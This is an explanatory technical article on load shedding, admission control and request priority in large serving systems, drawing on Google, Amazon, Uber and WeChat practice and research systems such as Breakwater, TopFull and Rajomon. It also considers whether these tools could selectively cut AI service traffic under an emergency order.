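# Load Shedding, Admission Control and Request Priority in Large Serving Systems, and Their Use on AI Traffic in an Emergency

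## How servers fail under overload and why refusing work helps

Load shedding means deliberately rejecting some of the requests sent to a computer service so that it can complete the rest in time. Websites, payment systems and large databases rely on it during overload, when requests arrive faster than the machines can complete them. It is part of admission control, the wider practice of deciding whether to accept, queue or refuse a request before starting work on it. Companies that offer AI models over the internet need it too, because every customer prompt is a request to a machine with limited capacity.

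### Requests, queues and timeouts

A request is a message in which one program, the client, asks another, the server, to do something, such as fetch a page, charge a card or answer a prompt. Large services place a gateway in front of their servers to receive requests and pass them on. Google's *Managing Load* describes the company's gateway, the Google Front End, which reads the address in each request to choose where to send it and stops sending traffic to servers that fail their health checks.

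When every server is busy, new requests wait in a queue. Most clients give up after a fixed time, called the timeout. An answer that arrives later is useless to them, although the server did as much work to produce it as any other answer. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, an engineer's account of practice at Amazon, Yanacek therefore judges a service by its goodput, the rate at which it completes requests while the answer is still useful to the caller. Goodput can be zero even when a server is fully busy, if every answer arrives after the timeout.

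### Waiting time near capacity

Queueing theory, the branch of probability that studies waiting lines, has a standard model for a single server, the M/M/1 queue. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate λ (a Poisson process). The time each one takes is also random, with an exponential distribution, and the server can complete μ of them a second on average. It takes them in order of arrival, and the queue has no maximum length. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting and service together, is

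T = 1/(μ − λ)

Take a server that handles 100 requests a second, so that each needs 10 milliseconds of work on average.

| Arrivals per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number of requests in the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 95 | 200 ms | 19 |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 95 to 99 a second adds about 4% to the traffic but makes the average request take five times as long. Because arrivals are random, they come in clusters, and each cluster leaves a backlog that only the spare capacity μ − λ can clear. These are long-run averages, and at 99 arrivals a second the queue would take several minutes to build up to the figure in the table.

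Real servers usually do worse than this, because μ falls as load rises. Yanacek explains that a machine with many requests in progress spends more of its time switching between them, competing for locks and cleaning up memory. It may also crash, which pushes its share of the traffic onto the remaining machines. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not end the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are up at any moment, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can restart and stay up.

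### A server at 120 requests a second

If 120 requests a second reach the same server, with a one-second timeout and an unlimited first-come, first-served queue, the formula no longer applies because there is no steady state. Ignoring random variation, the backlog grows by 20 requests every second. After five seconds it holds 100 requests, which is one second of work, so a client that arrives then will time out just as its turn comes. The server spends the sixth second on the requests ahead of that client. After that, it still completes 100 requests a second, but none are useful because each client has timed out by the time the server starts on its request.

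An overloaded server can keep failing after the excess traffic ends. After a minute of overload, the queue holds 1,200 requests and the wait is twelve seconds. If traffic then drops to 80 requests a second, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a second, and the wait stays above the timeout for another 55 seconds. One minute of 20% too much traffic has therefore caused the loss of nearly two minutes of useful service. This assumes that clients don't resend their requests. If they do, useful work can stay near zero long after the spike has ended, as *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates.

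Suppose instead that the queue has 20 places and the server refuses any request that arrives when it is full. An accepted request waits at most about 0.2 seconds, and the server almost never runs out of work. It completes close to 100 requests a second, all in time, and refuses about 20. About one client in six gets an immediate error, whereas in the earlier case every client would have waited a second without getting a useful response.

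A queue that is too short or too long reduces goodput. With the random arrivals and service times of the M/M/1 model, a queue with 20 places gives a goodput of about 99.6 requests a second. With only four places, the queue sometimes empties and leaves the server idle, which lowers goodput to about 90. With a hundred places, exactly one timeout's worth of work, the server stays busy but more than a third of its answers are late. For steady traffic, Google advises a queue no longer than half the number of threads (the workers inside a server that each handle one request at a time). If the queue is ten times the number of threads and full, a request that needs 100 milliseconds of processing takes 1.1 seconds. Gmail often runs its servers without a queue and sends requests to another machine when all the threads are busy. A longer queue can be justified when traffic comes in bursts.

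Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, ran much the same experiment on an AI server. They used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on a single graphics processor that could complete 2.78 calls a second. They sent calls at 2.7 times that rate for 107 seconds, then at 0.6 times that rate for twelve minutes. Clients gave up after 120 seconds. Without retries, service took eight to nine minutes to recover. With up to three retries per call, no call from those twelve minutes received its answer. Capping vLLM's own queue at 100 calls restored service right away, even with retries.

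The cap reduced the share of calls from the burst itself that got an answer from 52% to 41%. A looser cap of 338, the most that the engine could clear within the 120-second timeout, restored service in only two of four runs. This resembles the earlier example of the hundred-place queue, though four runs are too few to estimate the risk.

Delaying every request a little, instead of refusing some, mostly hides the overload. In tests of scheduling for language models, *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) compared several ways of handling excess load. Goodput collapsed under a mild policy that postponed requests and refused none. A harsh policy that refused many requests did better.

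*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) disputes that shedding is the right remedy, comparing it to treating the fever and leaving the virus. In the example it analyses, repeated attempts swamp a server, and the failure disappears without any shedding once clients wait longer after each attempt. This is a good argument about overloads that retries sustain, but it doesn't apply when a server that can complete 100 requests a second receives requests from 120 different people every second.

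### Rate limits and extra machines

Rate limiting also protects servers, and people often confuse it with load shedding. A rate limiter sets a fixed limit for each customer, such as 50 requests a second, and applies it however busy the system is. A load shedder responds to the state of the whole system and, in its simplest form, ignores who sent the request. Tarjan makes this distinction for the payment company Stripe in *Scaling your API with rate limiters*. In one month, Stripe's per-user limiter rejected millions of requests, while the load shedder that acts when workers are busy, which is Stripe's last resort, rejected 100. Terms vary across the industry. Microsoft, for example, uses "throttling" both for limits at the gateway and for limits that depend on system health or queue depth.

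Per-customer rate limits can't guarantee that a server stays within its capacity, because they usually add up to more than the server has. In an example from Google's *Handling Overload*, a service with 10,000 processors promises four large customers a combined 13,000, on the assumption that they won't all use their full share at once. If they do, every customer is within its limit and the service is overloaded. A rate limit can also turn a customer away when half the server's capacity is unused.

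*How Uber Conquered Database Overload* (Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma, 2026) describes a further problem with fixed quotas on Uber's databases. A query that scanned a whole table to return one row used no more quota than a query that read a single row. Uber eventually moved the decision to refuse requests into the storage servers, where a controller rejects any excess immediately. Under overload, the new system completed 5,400 requests a second, compared with 3,000 under the earlier limiter. Uber changed other things at the same time, including which requests it drops first, so the whole gain can't be attributed to early refusal.

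Autoscaling automatically adds machines as traffic grows, which addresses the shortage of capacity directly. It is the better answer when there is time for it, but a new machine has to start, load its software and fill its caches, which typically takes minutes. The server in the example above lost all its goodput in six seconds. Extra machines also may not relieve the bottleneck. If every request is waiting for a slow database, more servers send the database more work, and Google warns that this can prevent it from recovering.

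Load shedding can also interfere with autoscaling and load balancing. If a shedder holds processor use at 70%, an autoscaler set to add machines at 75% will never add any. Google describes a fictional dress shop that runs in three regions, one of which starts shedding load slightly before the others. The load balancer measures how full each region is by its processor use. Because refusing requests takes little processor time, the load balancer treats that region as the most efficient and sends it even more traffic. The region ends up with 400 requests a second, most of which fail, while the other two get 40 each.

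The mobile game Pokémon GO failed in this way. Its developer, Niantic, had tested for five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but traffic at launch in 2016 reached nearly fifty times the estimate. When demand later exceeded the game's capacity during a move to Google's load balancers, the game's servers became extremely slow instead of refusing requests. The resulting timeouts and retries halved the worldwide capacity of Google's load-balancing service. Google's engineers gave the game its own pool of gateways and then, with Niantic's consent, capped the traffic those gateways would accept. Niantic could restore normal operation and start adding capacity only once the cap was in place.

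### What a refusal costs

A server has to receive a request, read it and send back an error before it can be rid of it. If serving a request takes c seconds of work and refusing one takes r, a server that faces λ arrivals a second can complete at most

(1 − λr)/(c − r)

of them a second. With c at 10 milliseconds and r at 0.1, the server completes 99.8 a second when 120 arrive, 91 when 1,000 arrive and about 50 when 5,000 arrive. At 10,000 it does nothing but refuse. If a refusal takes 5 milliseconds, half the work of an answer, goodput is already down to 80 at 120 arrivals and reaches zero at 200. Refusing still beats an unlimited queue at 120 arrivals, but it stops helping as λr approaches 1.

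Some services are near that limit. Google gives the example of requests that only look up a value in memory, where handling the message takes more work than finding the answer. Cho, Saeed and colleagues (2020), in *Overload Control for μs-Scale RPCs with Breakwater*, measured the effect with requests that took 10 microseconds on average. Even after they tuned the server's dropping rule for the best result, goodput fell as demand rose, because the processor was busy receiving requests and sending failure messages. Their solution lets clients send requests only after the server has granted them a credit. Yanacek reports that a stray log statement or a socket setting can also accidentally make dropping a request take far more work than necessary, which is one reason Amazon tests its services well past the point where goodput levels off.

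Refusing a request uses the fewest resources when it happens as far from the server as possible, at the gateway or in the operating system's firewall. But a proxy in front of the server has less accurate information about the server's load and can't easily distinguish important traffic from the rest, so Amazon sheds load in several layers.

AI inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, is at the favourable end of this scale. Zhang and Wang's test ran at 2.78 calls a second, so each call used about a third of a second of the graphics processor's capacity. Passing a call through their proxy added 3 milliseconds. Refusing a call at the proxy should take no longer than that, and it uses no graphics processor time. Traffic would have to exceed capacity many times over before refusals alone became a burden.

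### From protecting servers to cutting traffic

When a service has collapsed completely, Google recommends letting in perhaps 1% of the traffic until most servers are healthy, then gradually raising the share. It advises operators to drop less important traffic first, if they can, and to consider switching off batch work such as index updates. Engineers thus already stop some kinds of work in an emergency to keep others running, provided the work is marked by kind.

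A government might want the same kind of cut if an AI service posed an immediate danger. It could issue an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to slow, suspend or stop the service, but still want hospitals and emergency dispatchers to keep the models they depend on while bulk document processing and unsupervised software agents stop. Could the tools engineers built to protect servers make this selective cut? A load shedder acts when servers are full, but the order might come when they are half empty.

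## How a server decides what it can accept

An admission controller repeatedly measures how full the server is, compares the measurement with a threshold, and admits or refuses the next request. Better controllers also change the threshold when it is wrong. The 20-place queue in the previous section is about the simplest case, because its threshold never changes. A limit of 20 suited a server that needs 10 milliseconds per request. If a software update raised that time to 100 milliseconds, a full queue would hold two seconds of work, and every answer would again arrive after the one-second timeout.

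### Requests per second and processor time

Google found that requests per second is a poor measure of a server's capacity, because requests differ so much in the work they need. Suppose nine requests in ten need 10 milliseconds of work and the tenth needs 100. The average is 19 milliseconds, so the server can complete about 53 requests a second, and an operator might set a limit of 50. If heavy requests later make up three in ten, capacity falls to 27 a second, and the limit admits almost twice as many requests as the server can handle. Google also tried to estimate the work from features of each request, such as how many keys it reads, but this failed because a new software version can suddenly reduce the work that some kinds of request need.

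Google measures a service's capacity directly in resources, for example 500 processor cores and a terabyte of memory in a data centre. It measures each request by the processor time it uses, corrected for differences between machines. Processor time alone is usually enough. In languages that reclaim memory automatically, a shortage of memory shows up as extra processor work. In other languages, Google can usually install enough memory and other resources that the processors run out first. Where that would be too expensive, it tracks each resource separately.

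Customer quotas use the same unit. In the example of the service with 10,000 processors, Gmail may use 4,000 processor-seconds per second, Calendar 4,000, Android 3,000, Google+ 2,000, and every other customer 500. The quotas add up to more than 10,000 because a strict division would leave processors idle whenever a customer used less than its share. Suppose Gmail is using 3,000, Calendar 2,500 and Google+ 1,000 when a bug pushes Android's demand to 6,000. Without quotas, total demand would be 12,500 and all four customers would get worse service. With quotas, the service refuses half of Android's work, which keeps total use at 9,500 and leaves the other three customers unaffected.

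Enforcing per-customer limits takes a lot of infrastructure. Google adds up each customer's use across all servers in real time and sends every server its current share of the limit. Uber tried something similar for its databases but abandoned it. Vaidya and colleagues give three reasons besides the faulty estimates of request load described earlier. Every request needed an extra network call to a shared counter, which added another possible point of failure. The layer that enforced quotas would have had to track the health of thousands of database partitions, and customers kept asking for quota changes. InfoQ's *Uber Moves from Static Limits to Priority-Aware Load Control for Distributed Storage* (2026) adds that the limits didn't stop customers from crowding out others on the same machines.

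Under an emergency order, an operator could set one customer's quota to zero even if half the machines were idle. The other controls in this section refuse requests only after signs of overload appear.

### Processor use, requests in progress and waiting time

Google most often protects an individual server with a signal called the executor load average. The server counts its active threads, meaning those that are running or waiting for a free processor. It smooths this count over time and starts refusing requests when the smoothed value exceeds the number of processors. Suppose a server with 16 processors has 12 active threads when one request splits into many small tasks and pushes the count to 60. If the smoothing has a time constant of one second and the burst lasts 50 milliseconds, the average rises only to about 14 and the server refuses no requests. If the 60 threads stay active, the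 average passes 16 in under a tenth of a second.

Processor use doesn't reveal a shortage of other resources. Cho and colleagues, who built Breakwater, point out that requests competing for a disk can be very slow while the processor is nearly idle. They also note that processor use can read 100% both when a server is doing useful work at full speed and when it has stopped producing anything useful. In later work on a system called Protego, Cho, Saeed and colleagues showed that programs waiting for locks on shared data can lose throughput while the processor is underused, and that using waiting time in the queue to decide what to accept doesn't reliably prevent this either.

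Another signal is the number of requests in progress. Little's law relates it to traffic and response time:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of requests in the system, λ is the average rate at which they enter, and W is the average time each one spends inside. The law holds for almost any stable system, regardless of the order in which requests are served. In the previous section's table, 95 requests enter the server each second and each stays for an average of 0.2 seconds, so the server holds an average of 19 requests.

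A service that spends most of its time waiting for a database might receive 400 requests a second, each taking 50 milliseconds, so about 20 are in progress at once. The operator limits this number to 40. If the database slows down and each request takes 200 milliseconds, 80 would be in progress without a limit, adding load to a database that is already slow. With the limit, the service admits 40/0.2 = 200 requests a second and refuses the other 200. A rate limit of 800 requests a second, also twice the normal level, would refuse none. Vaidya and colleagues prefer to count requests in progress because the count rises both when traffic grows and when work slows down.

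Large and small requests still count the same, so Uber added separate checks for callers that send a few very large writes, for traffic that concentrates on one part of the data, and for servers that run short of memory.

Waiting time in the queue is closer to what clients care about than the number of requests waiting. Five waiting requests might mean five milliseconds of delay or five seconds, so Cho and colleagues measure the delay itself and derive its target from the response time the service has promised. Because a request passes through more than one queue, their server adds together how long the oldest item in each queue has waited. This total can mislead, since a single slow request may hold up others behind it on one processor core while the remaining cores are free. That is a fault in how the server distributes work, and they changed the way their server uses threads to avoid such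 false alarms.

### CoDel and the order of service

A long queue can be useful if it absorbs a burst of traffic and then empties. *Controlling Queue Delay* (Nichols and Jacobson, 2012) describes a way to recognise harmful queues in network routers. In its example, a connection needs 20 packets in transit to keep a link busy but sends 25, so five packets are always waiting, which adds delay without increasing throughput. The shortest recent wait reliably distinguishes this kind of queue from a useful one, while the queue's length and the time since it was last empty do not. If every packet in the past 100 milliseconds waited longer than 5 milliseconds, the queue has not drained in that time.

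Their rule, CoDel (short for "controlled delay"), works as follows:

1. Stamp each packet with the time it arrives.
2. When a packet reaches the front, calculate how long it has waited.
3. If the wait is below 5 milliseconds, or the buffer holds less than one full-sized packet, drop nothing.
4. If waits have stayed above 5 milliseconds for a full 100 milliseconds, drop a packet.
5. If waits remain too long, keep dropping, with a gap of 100/√n milliseconds after the nth drop. The gaps are 100, 71, 58, 50 and so on.
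6. Stop when a wait falls below 5 milliseconds. If the trouble soon returns, resume at about the earlier rate.

Nichols and Jacobson chose these constants by experiment. A target below 5 milliseconds left some links underused, and raising it above 5 milliseconds brought almost no benefit. In a simulation where a link's speed jumped between 1 and 100 megabits a second, an ordinary buffer delayed packets by up to ten seconds, while CoDel adjusted to each new speed within about 100 milliseconds. They warned that only deployment could properly test the method.

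The dropping schedule assumes that senders slow down when they lose a packet, as internet connections using TCP do, but a server's clients may keep sending at the same rate. In that case, the schedule raises the drop rate by only about 50 requests per second each second. A server receiving 900 more requests per second than it can handle would need 18 seconds to reach a drop rate that matches the excess.

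*Fail at Scale*, Maurer's 2015 account of outages at Facebook, describes a cruder version for servers. When a request arrives, the server checks whether its queue has been empty at any time in the last 100 milliseconds. If it has, the request may wait up to 100 milliseconds. Otherwise, it may wait up to 5 milliseconds. The server discards requests that exceed their limit. Maurer reports that these two values worked for a wide range of services without tuning, whereas limits on queue length had needed tuning for each service.

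Facebook's servers also switch from taking the oldest request first to taking the newest first when a queue starts to form. In the earlier example, 120 requests a second reach a server that can complete 100. If the server takes the oldest first and the queue is unlimited, every request eventually times out before its turn. Taking the newest first means the server always works on a request whose client is still there. Under the same assumptions of random arrivals and service times, five requests in six get an answer after an average wait of about 50 milliseconds. The sixth stays behind newer requests, and its client waits the full second without getting an answer. With the 5-millisecond limit added, the server discards that request almost at once and can report an error.

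### Limits that adjust themselves

Uber's databases used CoDel after the quotas failed, with separate queues for reads, writes and slow background operations. CoDel kept core functions running during overload. But its fixed limit on waiting time, around 5 milliseconds, led servers to reject requests during short bursts that they could have absorbed, and the rejected clients then all retried at once. According to Vaidya and colleagues, the fixed limits also needed frequent manual tuning, and the queues dropped urgent and trivial requests alike.

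The replacement, Cinnamon, sets its queue timeout from recent response times and uses a PID controller to decide what share of requests to refuse. The controller combines the current error (the gap between a measured value and its target), the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, which helps it reach the target without overshooting. Uber found that this quickly produced a stable rejection rate, which CoDel had not.

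Uber compared Cinnamon under overload with a token-bucket limiter, which hands out permits at a set rate and in Uber's case let excess requests accumulate in memory. With Cinnamon, the slowest 1% of writes took at least 1.0 seconds, down from 3.1 seconds. Memory use peaked at 1 gigabyte instead of 5 to 6, and the number of lightweight threads at 10,000 instead of 150,000. The rise in throughput described earlier comes from the same comparison. Vaidya and colleagues give no such figures for Cinnamon against CoDel, so the measurements are good evidence for refusing requests early but only weak evidence that adaptive limits work better than fixed ones.

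Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* (2023) explains how Cinnamon sets the number of requests allowed in progress. Every 2 to 30 seconds, Cinnamon takes the 90th percentile of the processing time of successful requests, excluding time in the queue, and compares it with a reference time. It lowers the limit if requests take much longer than the reference, raises it if they take about as long or less, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

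Uber's engineers describe a production service that became overloaded because another service it depended on had slowed down, even though its own traffic hadn't grown and it had processor time to spare. The tuner cut the number of requests in progress, which kept the slow service from collapsing, and the median response time didn't change.

### Thresholds that are too high, too low or too late

Setting the limit too low wastes capacity. If the operator in the database example had allowed only 10 requests in progress, the service would have admitted 200 requests a second on a normal day and turned away half its users. A limit of 400 requests in progress would have been too high to have any effect when the database slowed down.

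Adaptive limits can drift too high or too low. In quiet periods, response times stay near the reference time, so the standard form of Uber's method keeps raising the limit. When an overload comes, the limit then takes far too long to fall. Uber now caps the limit at ten times the number of requests in progress and sets a floor equal to the number of processor cores. In one load test, the limit fell to its floor of 16 and stayed there, which suggested that the reference time was wrong. The tuner discarded the reference time, and the limit settled at 18.

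A long overload can distort the reference response time. The standard method periodically resets it to a recent response time, but during an overload all recent times are slow. Slow responses then count as normal, the tuner admits more requests, and the next reset sets an even slower reference. To prevent this, Uber's tuner checks whether throughput was higher when more requests were in progress over the last 50 intervals. If throughput was lower, the tuner reduces the limit at the next reset.

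How late a signal can be depends on how severe the overload is. While the controller is unaware of the problem, the backlog grows by λ − μ requests a second, and the server needs 1/μ seconds to clear each one. The wait therefore reaches the timeout τ after

d = τμ/(λ − μ)

seconds. For a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second and a one-second timeout, this gives the five seconds of the earlier example when 120 requests arrive per second, one second when 200 arrive, and about a ninth of a second when 1,000 arrive. A processor reading averaged over a minute is useless in all three cases. Delay also causes trouble on the way down. After the controller has cut traffic enough, the old backlog keeps waiting times high for a while, and a controller that reacts to them will go on cutting until the server is half idle.

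Slow services take longer to measure. Uber's tuner acts only after at least 250 requests have arrived or 30 seconds have passed. The language-model server in Zhang and Wang's experiment completed 2.78 calls a second, so it would have needed a minute and a half to reach 250.

### Breakwater's credits

Large applications divide their work among many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to each other. Each can run its own admission controller, but controllers that look only at their own machine can waste a lot of work. *TopFull* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which service A can handle 10,000 requests a second and service B only 3,000. Each second, 10,000 requests arrive that need both services, and another 10,000 that need only A. If A divides its capacity equally, it processes 5,000 of each kind, and B then rejects 2,000 that A has already processed.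 The application completes 8,000 requests a second. It could complete 10,000 if A accepted only the 3,000 that B can handle and used the rest of its capacity for requests that need only A.

Uber makes the decision at the storage server, which has the best information about load. But refusing a request there wastes the work earlier services have done on it. Three research systems try to avoid this waste by sending information about load back towards the clients.

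Breakwater does so between one server and its clients, who need a credit for every request they send. Once per network round trip, the server compares the queueing delay d with a target d₀ and updates the total number of credits C:

- if d is below d₀, C becomes C + A;
- otherwise, C becomes C × max(1 − β(d − d₀)/d₀, 0.5).

A grows with the number of clients, and β sets how strongly the server reacts. In tests, Cho and colleagues used a target of 80 microseconds and a β of 2%, so a delay of twice the target removes 2% of the credits. A round trip took 10 microseconds, so repeating that cut every round trip would halve the total in about a third of a millisecond. The server sends credits on ordinary replies to avoid extra messages. Because it doesn't know exactly which clients have work waiting, it hands out a few too many credits and drops requests if the delay reaches twice the target.

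The test bench had eleven machines, one as the server and ten imitating 1,000 clients. Requests needed 10 microseconds on average, and the server could complete about 850,000 a second. Cho and colleagues compared Breakwater with SEDA, an older design in which clients limit their own rate, and with DAGOR, WeChat's priority-based system. With demand at twice capacity, Breakwater's goodput was 5.7% higher than SEDA's and 6.2% higher than DAGOR's. The systems differed much more in how quickly they recovered from a sudden jump in demand to 1.4 times capacity. Breakwater was stable again in under 20 milliseconds, DAGOR in 500 milliseconds and SEDA in 1.58 seconds.

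Breakwater shares credits unfairly when there are fewer credits than clients. It favours clients whose requests it is already processing, because it can attach new credits to their replies.

### TopFull's control at the entry point

TopFull refuses requests only at the entry point of the application, before any service has done work on them. A central controller follows the path each kind of request takes through the services and checks every second which services are overloaded. It lowers the admission rate for kinds of request that use an overloaded service, and raises a rate again only if no service on that kind of request's path is overloaded. Kinds of request that share no overloaded service get separate controllers, which can act at the same time. Each controller changes its rate by up to 50% per step. It learns how large a step to take by trial and error, first in a simulator and then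 for 12 hours on the real application.

Park and colleagues tested TopFull on Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of 11 services, with 2,600 simulated users who each sent one request a second. They wrote their own versions of DAGOR and Breakwater for comparison. TopFull's average goodput was 1.82 times DAGOR's and 2.26 times Breakwater's. Breakwater was at a disadvantage because it was designed for a single server and its clients, but the test applied it separately between each pair of services. If two services in a row each refuse 30% of requests at random, for example, only 49% get through both.

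Much of TopFull's lead seems to come from its learned controller. When Park and colleagues replaced it with fixed steps, a 5% cut under overload and a 1% rise otherwise, goodput on the same application fell by 34%. If the two tests are comparable, control at the entry point without the learned controller gives about 1.2 times the goodput of DAGOR, which uses the same fixed steps. Step size also affects recovery time. After an overload, TopFull reached its best goodput in 5 seconds. DAGOR took 27 seconds with 5% cuts and 19 seconds with 10% cuts, and it never settled with 50% cuts.

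TopFull's entry point holds a separate rate limit for each kind of request, which it identifies by web address. An operator could carry out an emergency order by setting some of those limits to zero by hand, provided the requests to be stopped have their own addresses, as paying and browsing do in an online shop. But a hospital and a document-processing company may well send their prompts to the same address of an AI service, in which case one limit would cover both.

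### Rajomon's prices

*Rajomon* (Xing, Giannoukos and colleagues, 2025) works without a central controller. Clients receive tokens at a steady rate and attach some to each request, and every service sets a price in tokens for each kind of request. Suppose the price of a login is 5 tokens and a client attaches 5. The first service admits the request and passes it on to two others, with the same 5 tokens each time. Those two have become busy and raised their prices to 7 and 8, so both refuse it and report their new prices. The first service adds the higher of the two to its own price and tells its clients the total, and they stop sending logins that carry too few tokens. When several services must drop half their requests, they drop the same half, because all the parts of a request carry the same number of tokens.

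The price rises by roughly 3 to 13 tokens for each millisecond of queueing delay above the threshold, and falls by one token when the delay is below half the threshold. To save work, services attach prices to only about a fifth of their replies.

Xing and colleagues ran their main tests on seven eight-core servers, with 1,000 connections sending requests. In a hotel-booking application, searches arrived at 4,000 a second for five seconds, then at a higher rate for ten seconds. Rajomon kept its goodput at about 3,000 a second. Above 12,000 arrivals a second, the researchers' own versions of DAGOR, Breakwater and TopFull achieved less than half that goodput. The table compares recovery times at high load with those from Breakwater's original test.

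| System | Recovery in Breakwater's test (one server) | Recovery in Rajomon's test (chain of services) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakwater | under 20 ms | about 4 s |
| DAGOR | 500 ms | 3 to 5 s in the hotel application |
| TopFull | not tested | often more than 5 s |
| Rajomon | not tested | under 1 s |

Rajomon's own figure may be a little too favorable. Rajomon took two seconds to reach its full goodput in the run that Xing and colleagues describe in detail, which had 10,000 searches a second.

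### Test benches and production

Each of the three systems performed best in its own developers' experiments, and the rankings of the others change from one experiment to the next. Breakwater beat DAGOR by 6% in the first test, but in TopFull's test DAGOR's goodput was about 24% higher than Breakwater's. These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Breakwater reacts within milliseconds to the queue in front of it, but in Rajomon's test the queue that mattered was several services away, and the first server took two seconds to detect any delay.

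The length of a test also affects the result. In Rajomon's test, Xing and colleagues measured only ten seconds of overload, and TopFull was out of service for the first four, or 40% of the period. In a ten-minute overload, those four seconds would have been less than 1%. A shop that expects an hour-long rush could reasonably choose TopFull, while Rajomon is better suited to spikes of a few seconds.

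Test conditions were also easier than production. In the Breakwater and Rajomon experiments, requests arrived at random around a rate that the researchers had chosen, so refused clients didn't add to the load by trying again. The researchers tuned each system's settings for the application under test, and in Rajomon's case on surges much like the ones they then measured. The standard form of Uber's limit tuner worked well in the laboratory, with steady traffic on identical machines. It couldn't cope with production, where, Uber reports, a batch job could multiply a service's traffic tenfold in seconds, and the same database might return one row or thousands. The percentages in the research papers are therefore a poor guide to what an operator would gain, but the problems the papers demonstrate are real, such as work wasted on requests that a later service will refuse. In data from 23,481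 services at Alibaba, Park and colleagues found that 44% of the request types that touched an overloaded service were potentially exposed to that kind of waste.

Rajomon also depends on honest clients. Xing and colleagues assume that the clients are programs, such as a company's own mobile app, that attach only the tokens they have received. A modified client could attach any number of tokens and outrank every other client. To prevent that, the servers would have to check the tokens each client attached against those it had received, which Xing and colleagues leave to future work.

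## How requests are labelled by importance

An admission controller limits how many requests a server accepts. If it has to refuse one request in six, choosing at random would make a card payment as likely to be refused as a nightly backup. Large services therefore label each request with its criticality, meaning how much harm its failure would do, and refuse the least critical requests first.

### Google's four levels

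Requests between Google's internal programs carry one of four values.

| Value | Meaning | Default for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Failure would have a serious effect that users notice | Nothing (reserved for the most critical requests) |
| CRITICAL | Failure would affect users, perhaps less severely | Production jobs |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Callers should expect some requests to fail | Batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later |
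| SHEDDABLE | Callers should expect frequent partial outages and occasional full ones | Nothing |

Each service should have enough machines for all the CRITICAL_PLUS and CRITICAL traffic it expects. Traffic at the two sheddable levels uses the remaining capacity.

When a customer has used up its quota, a server refuses that customer's requests at one level only if it is already refusing all of them at every lower level. As the server's own load rises, it refuses each level at a different threshold. For example, it might refuse SHEDDABLE requests above 70% processor use, SHEDDABLE_PLUS above 80%, CRITICAL above 90% and CRITICAL_PLUS only above 97%. Google's client software, which holds back requests when a server keeps refusing them, also counts refusals separately for each level.

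Loading one page can trigger requests to many services, and those behind the first server can't prioritise requests by label unless the label is passed on. Google's communication software therefore copies a request's label onto every further request the server sends to answer it, unless a programmer overrides this. Many Google systems previously had their own labels, which often didn't match. Google now sets the label as close as possible to the user's browser or phone, usually in the server that builds the web page, and a database many steps later refuses requests according to that label.

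A request's importance is separate from its urgency. The suggestions that appear while someone types a search are urgent because they are useless once the person has finished typing, but they are expendable because the search works without them. Google treats them as highly sheddable requests with a tight deadline. A payroll run, by contrast, can wait until the night but has to succeed. An overloaded server that put the most urgent requests first would use its capacity on suggestions.

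### Tasks that need several calls

Labels that travel with a request also reduce the waste described in the previous section, where one service works on requests that a later one refuses. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, which then ran more than 3,000 services on over 20,000 machines.

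Suppose a task has to call an encryption service twice, once to decrypt some data and once to encrypt the result. Calls arrive at twice the rate the service can handle, so it refuses half of them at random. Each call has a 50% chance of success, so the task has a 25% chance. The service is working at full capacity, but half the calls it completes belong to tasks that fail. If it accepted both calls from some tasks and neither call from the others, half the tasks would succeed. The gap widens as the number of calls per task grows. With four calls per task and the same overload, one task in sixteen succeeds under random refusal, but half still succeed if the service accepts or refuses all of a task's calls together.

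Labelling requests only by kind doesn't let a server choose which requests of the same kind to refuse. Suppose an overloaded server has room for some chat messages but not all. If they all have the same priority, it can only accept all of them or none. It therefore alternates between refusing them all, which leaves capacity unused, and accepting them all, which overloads it again, so chance determines which messages it refuses.

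### WeChat's DAGOR

WeChat's system, DAGOR, gives each request two priorities when it arrives. The first, the business priority, depends on the action. Login ranks highest, because users can do nothing without it. Payments rank above messages, and messages above Moments, the app's social feed. WeChat's logs support ranking payments above messages, since users complained 100 times as much about payment outages as about message outages of similar length. The priorities are in a table with a few tens of entries, which engineers change once or twice a year. Any action missing from the table gets the lowest priority, whereas Google by default gives an unlabelled request from a production job the second-highest level.

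The second priority depends on the user. A hash function, which turns an input into a seemingly arbitrary number, assigns each user ID to one of 128 levels. WeChat changes the function every hour, so a user with a low priority one hour will probably have a different priority the next. Every further request that the original one triggers carries both of its priorities.

Each server measures how long requests wait in its queue and computes the average every second or every 2,000 requests, whichever comes first. It counts as overloaded if the average exceeds 20 milliseconds, far below the 500 milliseconds after which a WeChat task times out. Zhou and colleagues chose waiting time over total response time because response time includes delays at other services, which can make a healthy server look overloaded. In their test, a version of DAGOR based on response time started refusing requests at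 630 a second, although the service could handle 750.

When a server is overloaded, it sets a target of 5% fewer requests than it has just admitted. When it is not, it raises the target by 1% of the requests that arrived. It counts recent requests at each combination of business and user priority, and uses the counts to set the cut-off that meets the target. Suppose an overloaded server has just admitted 600 logins, 500 payments and 900 messages, and messages have the lowest business priority. Its new target is 1,900 requests, 100 fewer than before. The messages are spread over 128 user levels, about seven to a level, so the server raises the cut-off by 15 levels. It then refuses messages from about 12% of users and still accepts every login and payment.

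A server includes its current cut-off in every reply. The servers that call it, known as upstream servers, store this value and stop sending requests that fall below it, so the overloaded server no longer has to receive and reject them.

Steps of 5% are slow when demand jumps, because a server needs 14 of them to halve the number of requests it admits. The 14 steps take under 1.5 seconds if 20,000 requests arrive each second, but 14 seconds if 2,000 or fewer arrive. This probably explains part of DAGOR's slow recovery in the tests of TopFull and Rajomon.

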